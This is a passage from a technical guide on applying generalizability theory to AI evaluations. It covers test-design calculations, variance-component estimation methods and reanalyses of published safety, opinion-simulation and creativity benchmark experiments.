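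Several designs reach 0.80. The one with five framings needs 190 answers from each model, and the one with ten needs 200. Woodward and Joe (1973) worked out how to find the smallest number of observations for a given coefficient. The best ratio of situations to framings is the ratio of their interactions with the model, here 12 to 3, or four situations for every framing. This gives 26.3 situations and 6.6 framings. Woodward and Joe rounded such results to the nearest whole numbers, but *Minimizing the Number of Observations* (1988) points out that rounding can miss the best design. Here, rounding gives 26 situations and seven framings, or 182 answers, while 29 situations and six framings reach 0.80 with 174.

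### The Spearman–Brown formula

With one random facet, the D study reduces to a formula that Spearman and Brown each published in 1910. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r].

In the earlier example with three models, a single situation had a coefficient of 0.333. Four situations give 4 × 0.333 / (1 + 3 × 0.333) = 0.667, as before. Eight would give 0.80, and 18 would give 0.90. The higher the coefficient already is, the more situations it takes to raise it by the same amount. Brennan (2003) calculates that going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

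With two random facets, the formula usually overestimates the coefficient, because it divides all of the error by k even if the researcher adds conditions of only one facet. In Brennan's example, students did five practical science tasks scored by one rater, and the coefficient was 0.70. The formula gives 0.82 for twice as many observations. But if the extra observations come from a second rater, the D study gives only 0.72, because adding a rater doesn't reduce the error from students' uneven performance across tasks. In the same data, ten tasks with one rater were more dependable than five tasks with three raters (0.80 against 0.70 for absolute scores), even though they involved fewer observations.

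For the honesty test, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.57 for ten situations, but the true figure is 0.41 when all ten use the same framing. The 0.57 is correct for a ten-answer test that puts each situation in a different framing, because the whole relative error of 30 is then divided by ten.

Such a nested design can require far fewer answers. If every situation has its own randomly chosen framing, and all models get the same pairs, 30 answers per model are enough for a coefficient of 0.80, compared with 174 in the best crossed design. In an essay example from Brennan (1992), using different raters for each prompt raises the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.76, because the raters added little error in the first design.

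This only works if 30 different framings exist. Writing 30 paraphrases is easy, but there may be only a handful of really different ways to present a choice. With five framings spread evenly over the situations, the model-by-framing term returns to 0.6 and the test needs about 70 situations. That still takes far fewer answers than 190, but nearly twice as many situations.

### Ranking two models, stating a score and passing a threshold

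A generalizability coefficient describes how well a test separates a group of models. People who use value scores usually want to draw a more specific conclusion, and the size of the test they need depends heavily on which conclusion it is.

Whether we can conclude that model A ranks above model B depends on the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is √(2 × 0.995) = 1.41 points for the test with 38 situations and five framings. If we require a gap of two standard errors, the test can separate models that are at least about 2.8 points apart. The universe scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, so if they are normally distributed, about two thirds of all pairs are closer than that. A test with a coefficient of 0.80 would put a randomly chosen pair in the right order about 85% of the time, but for most pairs it could not show convincingly that the order was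 right.

Separating models with closer scores takes a much larger test. Two models 2 points apart require 53 situations in 12 framings, or 636 answers from each model. For a gap of 1 point, the researcher needs more than 24 framings, however many situations there are.

For the conclusion "this model scores about 70", the relevant error is absolute error. With 38 situations and five framings, the absolute error variance is 1.942, which gives a standard error of 1.39 points and a dependability coefficient of 0.67. Brennan (1992) treats one standard error either side of a score as a 68% interval, with the usual caveats. For a score of 70, that interval is roughly 68.6 to 71.4, and an interval of about 95% is 67.2 to 72.8.

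With ten framings, a dependability coefficient of 0.80 requires 68 situations. That is 680 answers, nearly four times as many as the smallest crossed design for ranking. With five framings, no number of situations is enough. A coefficient of 0.80 allows an error variance of 1, and the framing component and its interaction with the model, which add up to 5, already contribute 5 / 5 = 1.

But someone who wants to report a score may not need a high dependability coefficient. If the score only has to be accurate to within 5 points, at two standard errors, twelve situations in two framings are enough, or 24 answers in all. The coefficient for that test is only 0.40, mostly because the models' scores are so similar.

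**This model passes a threshold.** Brennan and Kane (1977) developed an index for decisions of this kind, described earlier in words:

index = [σ²(model) + (average − threshold)²] / [σ²(model) + (average − threshold)² + absolute error variance].

The average is taken over all the models. In practice it is an estimate, which makes its squared distance from the threshold slightly too large, so Brennan (2003) subtracts a correction. The further the threshold lies from the average, the smaller the test can be. These are the smallest crossed tests for which the index reaches 0.80.

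| Threshold | Situations | Framings | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (the average) | 68 | 10 | 680 |
| 72 or 68 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| 75 or 65 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 80 or 60 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The index equals the ordinary dependability coefficient when the cut score is at the average, and it is higher everywhere else. *Using Generalizability Theory to Estimate the Dependability of Individual Cut Scores* (2025) illustrates this with a questionnaire scale for neuroticism.

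Three answers are enough in the last row only because nearly all of the models are far below 80, so a decision to fail them would rarely be wrong. The standard error of a single model's score would be 4.7 points, so a model with a universe score of 79 could easily pass. The index describes decisions about the group, and it isn't the percentage of models that the test classifies correctly. Researchers use separate measures of classification consistency to estimate how often models would get the same verdict on a new version of the test. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, distinguish this consistency from classification accuracy.

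For a decision about one model, comparing its distance from the threshold with the absolute standard error is more useful. If the threshold is 75 and a model scores 78 on the test with 38 situations and five framings, it is 2.2 standard errors above the threshold. A model that scored 76 would be less than one standard error above, and would be worth testing further before passing it. A developer could therefore start every model on a short test and spend most of the budget on the borderline ones.

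### New situations or more runs

So far, each combination of situation and framing has had one run. For the same number of answers, adding situations is always at least as good as adding runs, because it reduces the model-by-situation error as well as the error from chance. The argument for extra runs is that situations cost money to write and check, while a run may cost a fraction of a cent.

To find the best balance, consider a test with a single, fixed framing. Let c(s) be the cost of a new situation, c(r) the cost of a run, and n(r) the number of runs per situation. A budget B pays for B / [c(s) + n(r) × c(r)] situations. The relative error variance is [σ²(model × situation) + σ²(run) / n(r)] divided by that number, so

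error variance × B = [σ²(model × situation) + σ²(run) / n(r)] × [c(s) + n(r) × c(r)].

When we multiply this out, two of the four terms don't depend on the number of runs. The other two are

σ²(model × situation) × n(r) × c(r) and σ²(run) × c(s) / n(r).

One rises with n(r) and the other falls, but their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal and solving for n(r) gives

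best n(r) = √{[σ²(run) × c(s)] / [σ²(model × situation) × c(r)]}.

The best number of runs per situation does not depend on the budget, so a larger budget should go to more situations. Sanders (1991), in *Alternative Solutions for Optimization Problems in Generalizability Theory*, uses the same reasoning in a more general form, with separate costs for each facet and each observation.

Suppose the model-by-situation component is 12, the whole residual of 15 is chance, and a new situation costs as much as ten runs. The formula gives √(15 × 10 / 12) = 3.5 runs. With a budget worth 1,000 runs, the options look like this:

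| Runs per situation | Situations | Relative error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 71 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.27 |

Four runs are clearly better than one, but the exact number hardly matters. Three runs would be almost as good.

The result has to be a whole number, and comparing one run with two shows that one is best whenever the expression under the square root is below 2. This happens if suitable situations already exist and cost nothing, if the model gives nearly the same answer each time a situation is repeated, or if its answers vary much more between situations than between runs of the same one. Each situation has to be written only once, but its runs have to be paid for with every model, so a study of 50 models should generally use more situations, and fewer runs of each, than a study of two.

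*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies this square-root rule to coding tests. The run variance was 0.28 times the variance between problems, so the best number of runs was 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio. The paper concludes that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 generations. But runs come in whole numbers, and a second run is better than a new problem only when the ratio reaches about seven. Five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost 88 times as much as a run. These figures come from code, where an answer is right or wrong. A model may well be less consistent when two values conflict, which would justify more runs.

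Even when one run is best for precision, a pilot study needs at least two to separate the two variances in the formula. If framing is a random facet, it is usually better to use an extra answer to put the same situation in a new framing than to repeat the prompt exactly, because a new framing averages out chance just as well and also reduces the framing error. Didenko and colleagues report a comparison by Wang and colleagues that gives some support for this, although the difference is small. At the same cost, three samples combined with changes in the order of the options gave 62.5% agreement for GPT-4, against 60.9% for six samples without those changes.

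Sanders shows how the need for whole numbers complicates the choice when there are two facets. In his example, each essay question costs 40 dollars, plus 80 dollars for each rater who grades all the students' answers to it, and the budget is 3,000 dollars. The ideal solution is 8.8 questions and 3.8 raters. Rounding up to nine and four costs 3,240 dollars, which is over budget. The best affordable design has eight questions and four raters, with a coefficient of 0.834. A computer can search the nearby whole numbers almost instantly, so there is little reason to rely on rounding.

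*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks, each with 1,000 items repeated five times, which takes a million calls per language model. With the variance components used above, the four repetitions after the first would cut each task's relative error variance by 44%. Spending those calls on new items instead would cut it by 80%, if those items existed.

The number of runs can also vary between situations. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that divides a budget between testing different tasks and repeating selected ones. On a coding benchmark, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. Doubling the number of outputs would narrow the intervals by about as much, since their width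 is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. It is not clear how much of the gain would carry over to value scores.

### No standard number of situations

The target of 0.80 is a convention, at which the standard deviation of the error is half that of the universe scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter uses 0.90 as its example target. For the honesty test, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise the share of randomly chosen pairs in the right order from about 85% to about 90%, again assuming normal distributions. Whether this is worth the money depends on the consequences of getting the order wrong.

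Michael Kane proposed dividing the standard error by the error the user can tolerate (discussed in Brennan, 2003). An error of an ounce is trivial on a bathroom scale but unacceptable on a laboratory scale for weighing tissue. Similarly, a standard error of 3 points on an honesty test might be harmless in a study of broad trends between model generations but too large for choosing between two similar models.

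The required number can vary a lot even with the same target and instrument. In the blood pressure study mentioned earlier, the researchers seem to have aimed for a dependability of about 0.80. They concluded that one reading was enough in the laboratory, but that systolic pressure needed at least six at home.

The number of situations needed also depends on how far the user wants to generalize. Lee and Harris stress that no definition of a replication is universally correct, and that the investigator has to choose one that suits the intended use of the scores. A company that will use only one framing, and so treats it as fixed, needs 16 situations for a coefficient of 0.80. A company that wants the ranking to hold across framings needs 29 situations in six framings. Both calculations use the same seven variance components.

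The number of answers needed also depends on which models are compared. If the models' universe scores had a variance of 1 instead of 4, the design with a separate framing for each situation would need 120 answers instead of 30. A test long enough to compare a mixed group of models may therefore be too short for comparing several versions of one model.

These calculations treat the components as known, but they are estimates, and a small error in one can change the answer considerably. With five framings and an estimated model-by-framing component of 3, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 takes 38 situations. The researcher needs only 25 if the true component is 2, but 75 if it is 4. If it is 5, no number of situations is enough.

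## Estimating variance components from model answers

The calculations so far used complete tables of numerical scores. Real data from language models often have gaps because some models refuse some dilemmas. Many answers are also choices between two options instead of ratings. Researchers mainly use mean squares, restricted maximum likelihood or Bayesian hierarchical models to estimate the components. These methods usually give similar results when the table is large and complete. Their results differ most when there are few language models, when answers are missing, or when a component is close to zero.

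### From mean squares to mixed models

Estimating variance components from mean squares requires little more than independent sampling of models and situations. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, this method takes the least computation but is also the crudest, because it uses only simple summaries of the data.

It handles missing answers poorly. Suppose model B in the earlier example had refused situation 1, where it scored 3. Its average over the other three situations would be 5.67 instead of 5, partly because situation 1 tends to produce low scores. A regression on model and situation accounts for this tendency by predicting a score of 5 for the missing answer, which brings B's average down to 5.5. The remaining half point of error comes from B's unusually low score in situation 1, which can't be predicted from its other answers.

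A mixed model makes this kind of adjustment while estimating the variance components. It has fixed effects for fixed facets and random effects for random ones. It assumes that the random effects follow a normal distribution around zero, and the software searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable. Plain maximum likelihood gives variances that are too low, because it treats the estimated averages as if they were known. This is like dividing the sum of squares for the model means 6, 5 and 4, which is 2, by three instead of by the two degrees of freedom. Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, corrects for this. With a complete table and no negative estimates, it gives the same results as mean squares.

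Messing used REML and tested it in simulations that broke its assumptions. With heavy-tailed scores, the predicted error variances were about 7% too low, which is tolerable for planning a test. The simulations did not cover tables with missing cells.

A researcher can code yes-or-no answers as 0 and 1 and use the same methods, which Messing considers adequate if between 30% and 70% of the answers are "yes". The alternative is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), in which the effects usually add on the log-odds scale.

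Some tests of ethics and safety already use such statistical models, but they use them to compare conditions or language models. *TRIAGE* (2024), which tests ethical decisions in simulated mass-casualty events, gave each language model nine versions of each question, and its analysis let the gaps between language models vary from question to question. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which covers benchmarks of social bias and safety, gave each prompt its own baseline but assumed that a condition such as access to search shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. If the shift differs between prompts, this analysis will give intervals that are too narrow for conclusions about new prompts.

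### Estimates at or below zero

Suppose the three models had been more alike, with a mean square of 1 instead of 4 and the other mean squares unchanged. The estimated model component would then be (1 − 1.333) / 4 = −0.083. Researchers who estimate components from mean squares usually set a negative estimate to zero and leave the other components unchanged. REML restricts variance estimates to zero or more, so it would estimate the model component as exactly zero, treat the differences between the model means as residual variation, and lower the residual component from 1.333 to (2 + 8) / 8 = 1.25. Software reports a zero estimate like this as a singular fit.

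A component estimated at zero may still be large enough to matter. One of Messing's analyses had 54,000 ratings but only five prompt wordings. The estimate for wording was 0.000, but its 95% interval reached 0.018. Zero estimates are common in small pilot studies and do more harm there. When Messing used only 30 items and three wordings from the same data, the predicted error variance was 25.5% too low, mainly because REML had set small components to zero.

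Tests of whether a variance component is zero also need an adjustment. Because a variance can't be negative, the usual likelihood-ratio test for a single component gives a p-value twice as large as it should be.

In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher first chooses a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each component, and then updates it with the answers. The resulting estimates are above zero and come with intervals, so when the data contain little information about a component, it gets a wide interval instead of a misleading zero. But the prior can largely determine the result when there are only a few models or wordings.

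### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The framework's statistical models follow the structure of the data, such as questions within benchmarks within subject areas, and use partial pooling, which pulls each estimate toward the average of its group.

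If we take the components as known in the honesty example, partial pooling would multiply each model's distance from the grand mean by the generalizability coefficient. Model A's average of 6 would become 5 + 0.667 × 1 = 5.67. A less dependable test has a lower coefficient, so its estimates move closer to the grand mean. Pooled estimates are closer to the universe scores on average, but they can hide outliers by making an unusually dishonest model with only a few answers look more ordinary than it is. Anyone looking for warning signs should therefore check the raw averages too.

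The first demonstration of HiBayES used answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated scores were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES estimated an overall score midway between the two areas, which is a better summary for someone who cares equally about both. In a value test with 500 privacy dilemmas and 50 honesty dilemmas, a plain average would similarly reflect mostly the privacy answers.

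The prior in this demonstration would be a poor choice for estimating variance components. It put about 95% probability on the standard deviation between areas being below 0.2 in log-odds, yet the two areas differed by about 1.8. The prior hardly affected the score for either area because there were thousands of answers. But it would strongly affect an estimate of the variance between areas, which would be based on only two areas. A researcher who wants to estimate variance components should use a wider prior and report how the results change under a different one.

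In a second demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks. They found similar differences using HiBayES and conventional t-tests, so the choice of method mattered little with this much data.

Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. A model usually solved a given task every time or never, so they used a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate and these rates can cluster near 0 and 1. It fitted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. Value scores will have a similar distribution if models always choose the same side of a given dilemma.

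*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler approaches. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of answers. This stability is a good reason to use hierarchical models in small studies, although a strong prior can make an estimate stable without making it accurate.

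The framework's rule for treating two models as equivalent seems too generous. Luettgau and colleagues require only that the narrower of the models' intervals lie entirely inside the wider one, but a model with very few answers has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. It would be safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the models and check whether it falls within a margin chosen in advance.

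### NIST AI 800-3

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3, takes a related approach. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. In generalizability theory, this is the choice between treating questions as a fixed facet and treating them as a random facet.

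NIST's *New Report* summarizes a study that fitted generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the answers of 22 frontier language models on three capability benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to the summary, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The GLMMs also gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions.

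The GLMMs divide the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency within a question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more from question to question.

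This division is at least as useful for values. If a model gives the honest answer 83% of the time, the variance of its single answers is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14, however the dishonest answers are distributed across dilemmas. The model might be honest in about five runs out of six in every dilemma, or always honest in 83% of the dilemmas and never in the rest. Repeated runs would reduce the error only if the model's answers to the same dilemma vary. If it always fails in certain dilemmas, a developer could look for what those dilemmas have in common.

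The distinction between fixed and random questions also applies to value measurements, but the component sizes from capability tests do not. A GLMM can describe a capability question, which has a right answer, by its difficulty. A dilemma between honesty and privacy may have no right answer, so its "difficulty" would be how strongly it pushes models in general toward one of the two. A model that favors honesty at work but privacy among friends has no single overall tendency, which would appear as model-by-situation interaction. According to Messing, the NIST method has no interaction terms and makes no predictions for other test designs. A researcher who wants to rank models by their values would have to add both.

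### Why shares depend on the scale

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. Suppose one model gives the honest answer 50% of the time in one situation and 95% of the time in another, and a second model's log-odds are higher by 1 in both. The second model's rates are then 73% and 98%. The gap in log-odds is the same in both situations, so there is no interaction between model and situation on that scale. In percentage points, the gap is 23 in the first situation and 3 in the second, so there is an interaction. Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on the scale the researcher chooses.

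This can change the results considerably. In Messing's safety data, three judges decided whether each of 141 answers was safe, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Messing analyzed these verdicts on both scales, and the table shows each component's share of the variance.

| Component | Probability scale | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Answer × judge | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Chance between runs | 28.5% | 1.8% |
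| Answer, within hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard category | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Answer × wording | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Others | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Disagreement among judges about which answers were safe accounts for 44% of the variance on one scale and 87% on the other. It is the largest component on both scales. Chance fell from second place to fourth, although Messing describes the ranking of the components as preserved.

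On the log-odds scale, researchers by convention set the chance component to π²/3, or about 3.29. If this is 1.8% of the total, the answer-by-judge component, at 87%, is about 159, a standard deviation of nearly 13. A log-odds of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, so the GLMM treats many verdicts as practically certain, probably because judges repeated them in almost every run. But a probability of 99.99% is hard to distinguish from one of 99.9999% with these data, even though the two are far apart in log-odds. The 87% therefore does not mean that judges disagreed twice as much as the 44% suggests.

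If the conclusion is about how often a model acts honestly, the components should be on the probability scale, where the D-study formulas apply directly. A researcher can still fit a GLMM, which keeps predicted rates from going above 100%, and then convert the results. To do this, the researcher calculates the fitted probability p for each combination of model and situation, then splits these probabilities into model, situation and interaction effects. The average of p × (1 − p) is the chance component. Each component's share of the variance still depends on how common honest answers are, so the shares may not hold for a test with a very different average rate of honest answers.

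Ratings raise a similar problem, because averaging them assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this assumption usually defensible when a scale has five or more fairly evenly spaced categories. Otherwise, researchers can fit a model that estimates the boundaries between categories.

### Few models and related models

Studies of language models often have thousands of answers but only a few models, and more answers can't make up for having few models when estimating how much models in general differ. The table shows 95% intervals for the test with 38 situations and five framings, where the model component was 4 and the generalizability coefficient was 0.80. The intervals assume the best possible conditions, in which the universe scores are normally distributed and known exactly, and the error variance is known.

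| Number of models | Model component | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 to 158 | 0.52 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.4 to 33 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.9 to 13 | 0.66 to 0.93 |
| 22 | 2.4 to 8.2 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| 50 | 2.8 to 6.2 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

Real intervals will be wider, and one of the crossed experiments in the next section, which used five models, produced a very wide one. Intervals will also be wide for any other facet with few levels, such as three wordings or two judges. With fewer than about ten models, it is probably better to treat the models as fixed and report the differences between them with standard errors. That is enough to say which of these models is more honest, without guessing about untested models.

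The table also assumes that the models are independent draws from a population, which is rarely true. Developers release several versions of a model, and some train their models on the outputs of other models. Suppose a study has 20 models, five from each of four developers, and half of the variance in universe scores is between developers. By a standard approximation, the study would estimate the model component about as precisely as it would with ten unrelated models.

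Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) splits each language's effect into a part shared by its family and a part of its own, and a researcher could do the same for models, treating developers as the families. But estimating the two parts separately takes a lot of data. In one of the paper's analyses, the interval for a correlation between individual languages ran from −0.67 to 0.98, which covers most of the possible range. A study of models from only four developers would have similar difficulty. A simple check is to leave out one developer at a time and see whether the conclusions change.

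### Paraphrases, refusals and extreme scores

Researchers often ask a language model to write the paraphrases for a test. Messing used Claude Opus 4.6 and describes the resulting wording component as a lower bound, because a model's paraphrases may be more alike than paraphrases by different people. The simulations included wordings of unequal quality, but they don't show what happens when all the wordings are too similar. Using several writers, both people and models, would help, and the original prompt should be one of the versions.

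Refusals are a harder problem because they are unlikely to be random. A mixed model can correct for missing answers if the available data explain why they are missing, for example if every model refuses more often in certain situations. It can't if a model refuses exactly when its answer would have been dishonest. In the example with model B, we could replace the missing answer with the lowest and highest possible scores. A 0 gives B an average of 4.25 and a 10 gives it 6.75, so B could be well below model A, which has 6, or above it. If a conclusion holds at both extremes, the refusal doesn't affect it. A refusal may also express a value, and then it should count as an answer. Messing dropped three refusals out of 144 answers, which probably made little difference, but a value test with sensitive dilemmas could have far more refusals.

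A test can't separate models whose scores are nearly all at the floor or ceiling, even if its overall coefficient is high. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that a benchmark may distinguish weak models from strong ones very reliably and still be almost useless for comparing the strong ones. Adding dilemmas on which the models disagree fixes this, but it also changes the universe of dilemmas, so a score of 60% on the new test describes honesty in difficult dilemmas and not in everyday use.

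Bootstrap intervals can also fail when a model is honest in every dilemma, because every bootstrap sample then gives 100% and the interval has no width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an artificial case to the data before resampling. In a value test, this could be an invented situation with mixed answers. The paper also describes two ways to resample grouped data. Resampling only whole situations, with all their answers, gives narrower intervals than also resampling the answers within each situation.

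### What to report

Readers need a few facts about a study to check its variance components or use them to plan another test. The entries below give these facts for an invented study.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | 12 models × 40 situations × 5 framings, fully crossed |
| Random facets | Situations and framings, with models treated as a sample |
| Components with intervals | Model: 4.0 (95% interval 2.0 to 11.5), and the same for every other component, including those estimated at zero |
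| Scale | Honesty ratings from 0 to 100, treated as evenly spaced |
| Runs per cell | 2, for a total of 4,800 answers |
| Missing answers | 31 refusals, with results under both extremes |

A report should also name the estimation method and any priors. Messing's checklist for studies of this kind adds the exact prompts, the version of each model, the date and the temperature. If researchers publish the individual answers as well, others can estimate the components on a different scale or with different facets treated as random. This can work even for older studies that used several prompts only to check their results, if the separate answers still exist.

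## Crossed experiments on safety, opinion and creativity scores

Very few studies of value scores publish variance components. Most experiments that cross several facets and report each one's share of the variance are about safety, political opinion or creativity. Their numbers don't apply to honesty or privacy, but the experiments show which interactions can be large and how easy it is to mistake a share of variance for a measure of dependability.

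### A safety score for five models

Gringras's scaffolding experiment is the closest published design to a G study that ranks models. Its four benchmarks test social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each of the six models answered directly and inside three scaffolds. The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticized its answer. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, had the model answer them separately, and combined the results. The analysis covered 60,112 answers.

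In the G study, models are the objects of measurement, and scaffolds and benchmarks are random facets. Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro because a different version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions. That left five models, four scaffolds (counting direct answers as one) and four benchmarks, or 80 cells. Each cell contains the proportion of safe answers over several hundred questions.

The generalizability coefficient for a model's average over all 16 conditions was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of what the paper calls the total random variance. This total appears to exclude overall differences between benchmarks. In a separate analysis of single answers, those differences accounted for 15.1% of the variance and the interaction for 1.9%.

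The coefficient is easier to judge in percentage points. The variance component for models was about 0.00069, so the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A coefficient of 0.251 implies a relative standard error of 4.5 points for each model and 6.4 points for the difference between two. Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 80.5% of the time, and the other four models between 66.8% and 70.5%. Opus is ahead of the next model by about one and a half standard errors, and the data provide almost no information about the order of the other four.

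Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the five models with replacement 10,000 times. A typical resample contains only three or four different models, so the estimates vary a lot. But the interval is wide mainly because there are only five models. It would still run from 0 to about 0.91 even if the universe scores were normally distributed and the error variance were known exactly.

The interval is so wide that the composite score could rank models well or no better than chance, so the estimate of 0.251 doesn't prove that safety scores are unreliable. Gringras concludes only that the data don't support using the composite to decide whether to release a model, which seems right. The coefficient exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the resamples, but this doesn't mean there is an 18.4% probability that the true value is above 0.70.

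Small changes to the analysis also moved the estimate a lot. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and 0.37 when Gringras used REML to include all six models. It was 0.00 on the data before exclusions, which removed only 4% of the records. All three intervals had a lower bound of zero.

A D study for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks gave a coefficient of 0.51. If the remaining error is inversely proportional to the number of benchmarks, a coefficient of 0.80 would require about 46. That estimate is at least as uncertain as the 0.51 it is based on.

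If we care only about these four benchmarks and so treat them as fixed, the published figures imply a coefficient of roughly 0.9. The same 80 numbers therefore measure quite well how the models compare on this mix of benchmarks, but poorly how they would compare on safety benchmarks in general. An honesty test with four kinds of dilemma could easily have the same problem.

Neither coefficient covers question format, because the G study used each benchmark in only one format. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras gave the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, models resisted sycophancy 19.6 points more often and gave unbiased answers 4.8 points more often. GPT-5.2 scored best on sycophancy in multiple-choice form, and Opus 4.6 scored best in open-ended form. Some of these differences could come from the scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice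 answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Map-reduce, which lowered safety by 7.3 points on average, also changed the format, because it usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question.

### Why a share of variance is not a coefficient

The shares Gringras reports for single answers, such as 15.1% for benchmarks and 1.5% for models, are eta-squared values. Eta-squared is a factor's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. It is the most common statistic in this literature, and it differs from both a variance component and a coefficient, as the three-model example used earlier shows.

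| Source | Sum of squares | Eta-squared | Share of the variance components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 36% | 30% |
| Situation | 6 | 27% | 10% |
| Residual | 8 | 36% | 60% |

Eta-squared overstates the importance of the models and situations because it doesn't subtract the chance variation in their averages. The generalizability coefficient, rather than eta-squared or the last column, measures how well the test ranks the models. For four situations, it leaves out the situation component and divides the residual by four, which gives 0.667.

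The gap matters more when an analysis includes only main effects. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh studied language models that stand in for survey respondents. Using a method they call Prompt Specification Curve Analysis, they listed 2,592 reasonable combinations of model, persona, framing, system instructions, temperature and number of examples. They ran 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters.

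On the gun control question, framing explained 16.0% of the variance and the choice of model 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model explained more than any other choice. Whether framing mattered more than the model therefore depended on the topic, even within one survey.

The model's 6.5% share of the variance is compatible with very different coefficients. Suppose each model gave 100 answers, spread evenly over five framings, and the shares can be treated as variance components. Framing and model leave 77.5% of the variance unexplained. If all of that is chance, averaging divides it by 100 and the coefficient is 6.5 / (6.5 + 0.775) = 0.89. If it is all interaction between model and framing, averaging divides it by only five and the coefficient is 6.5 / (6.5 + 15.5) = 0.30. The main effects alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

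Crainic and colleagues wanted to know whether the partisan gap in the simulated answers persists when the prompt changes, not to rank models. The gap mostly persisted, with the expected direction in 95% of cases on two questions and 83% on the third. Its size was less accurate. On the well-posed questions, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among real respondents.

### Calculating coefficients from published components

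If a study reports random components, including the interaction, readers can calculate the coefficient themselves. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models were asked to think of uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered each of ten versions of the prompt 100 times. Fluency was the number of ideas, and an automatic system scored their originality. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the variance shares, treating models as the objects of measurement and prompts as a random facet.

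| | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance between runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Generalizability coefficient, one answer | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Generalizability coefficient, ten prompts with one run each | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The model explains less of the variance in originality (0.41) than in fluency (0.51), yet a single answer ranks the models more reliably on originality. Prompts change originality scores a great deal, but most of that change is the same for all models and doesn't affect their order. The model's share of the variance is the dependability of one answer as an absolute score, which is a different coefficient from the one for ranking.

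With ten prompts, one run of each is nearly enough. All 100 runs would raise the coefficient for originality only from 0.95 to 0.97.

These coefficients are high, but they describe one task about one object. In the terms of a value test, the study has a single situation, so any tendency a model has to be inventive about bottles in particular counts as part of its universe score. The ten prompts also mix small changes, such as spelling errors, with instructions to reason step by step or to act as a creative person. A researcher who cares only about paraphrases would need a separate variance component for them.

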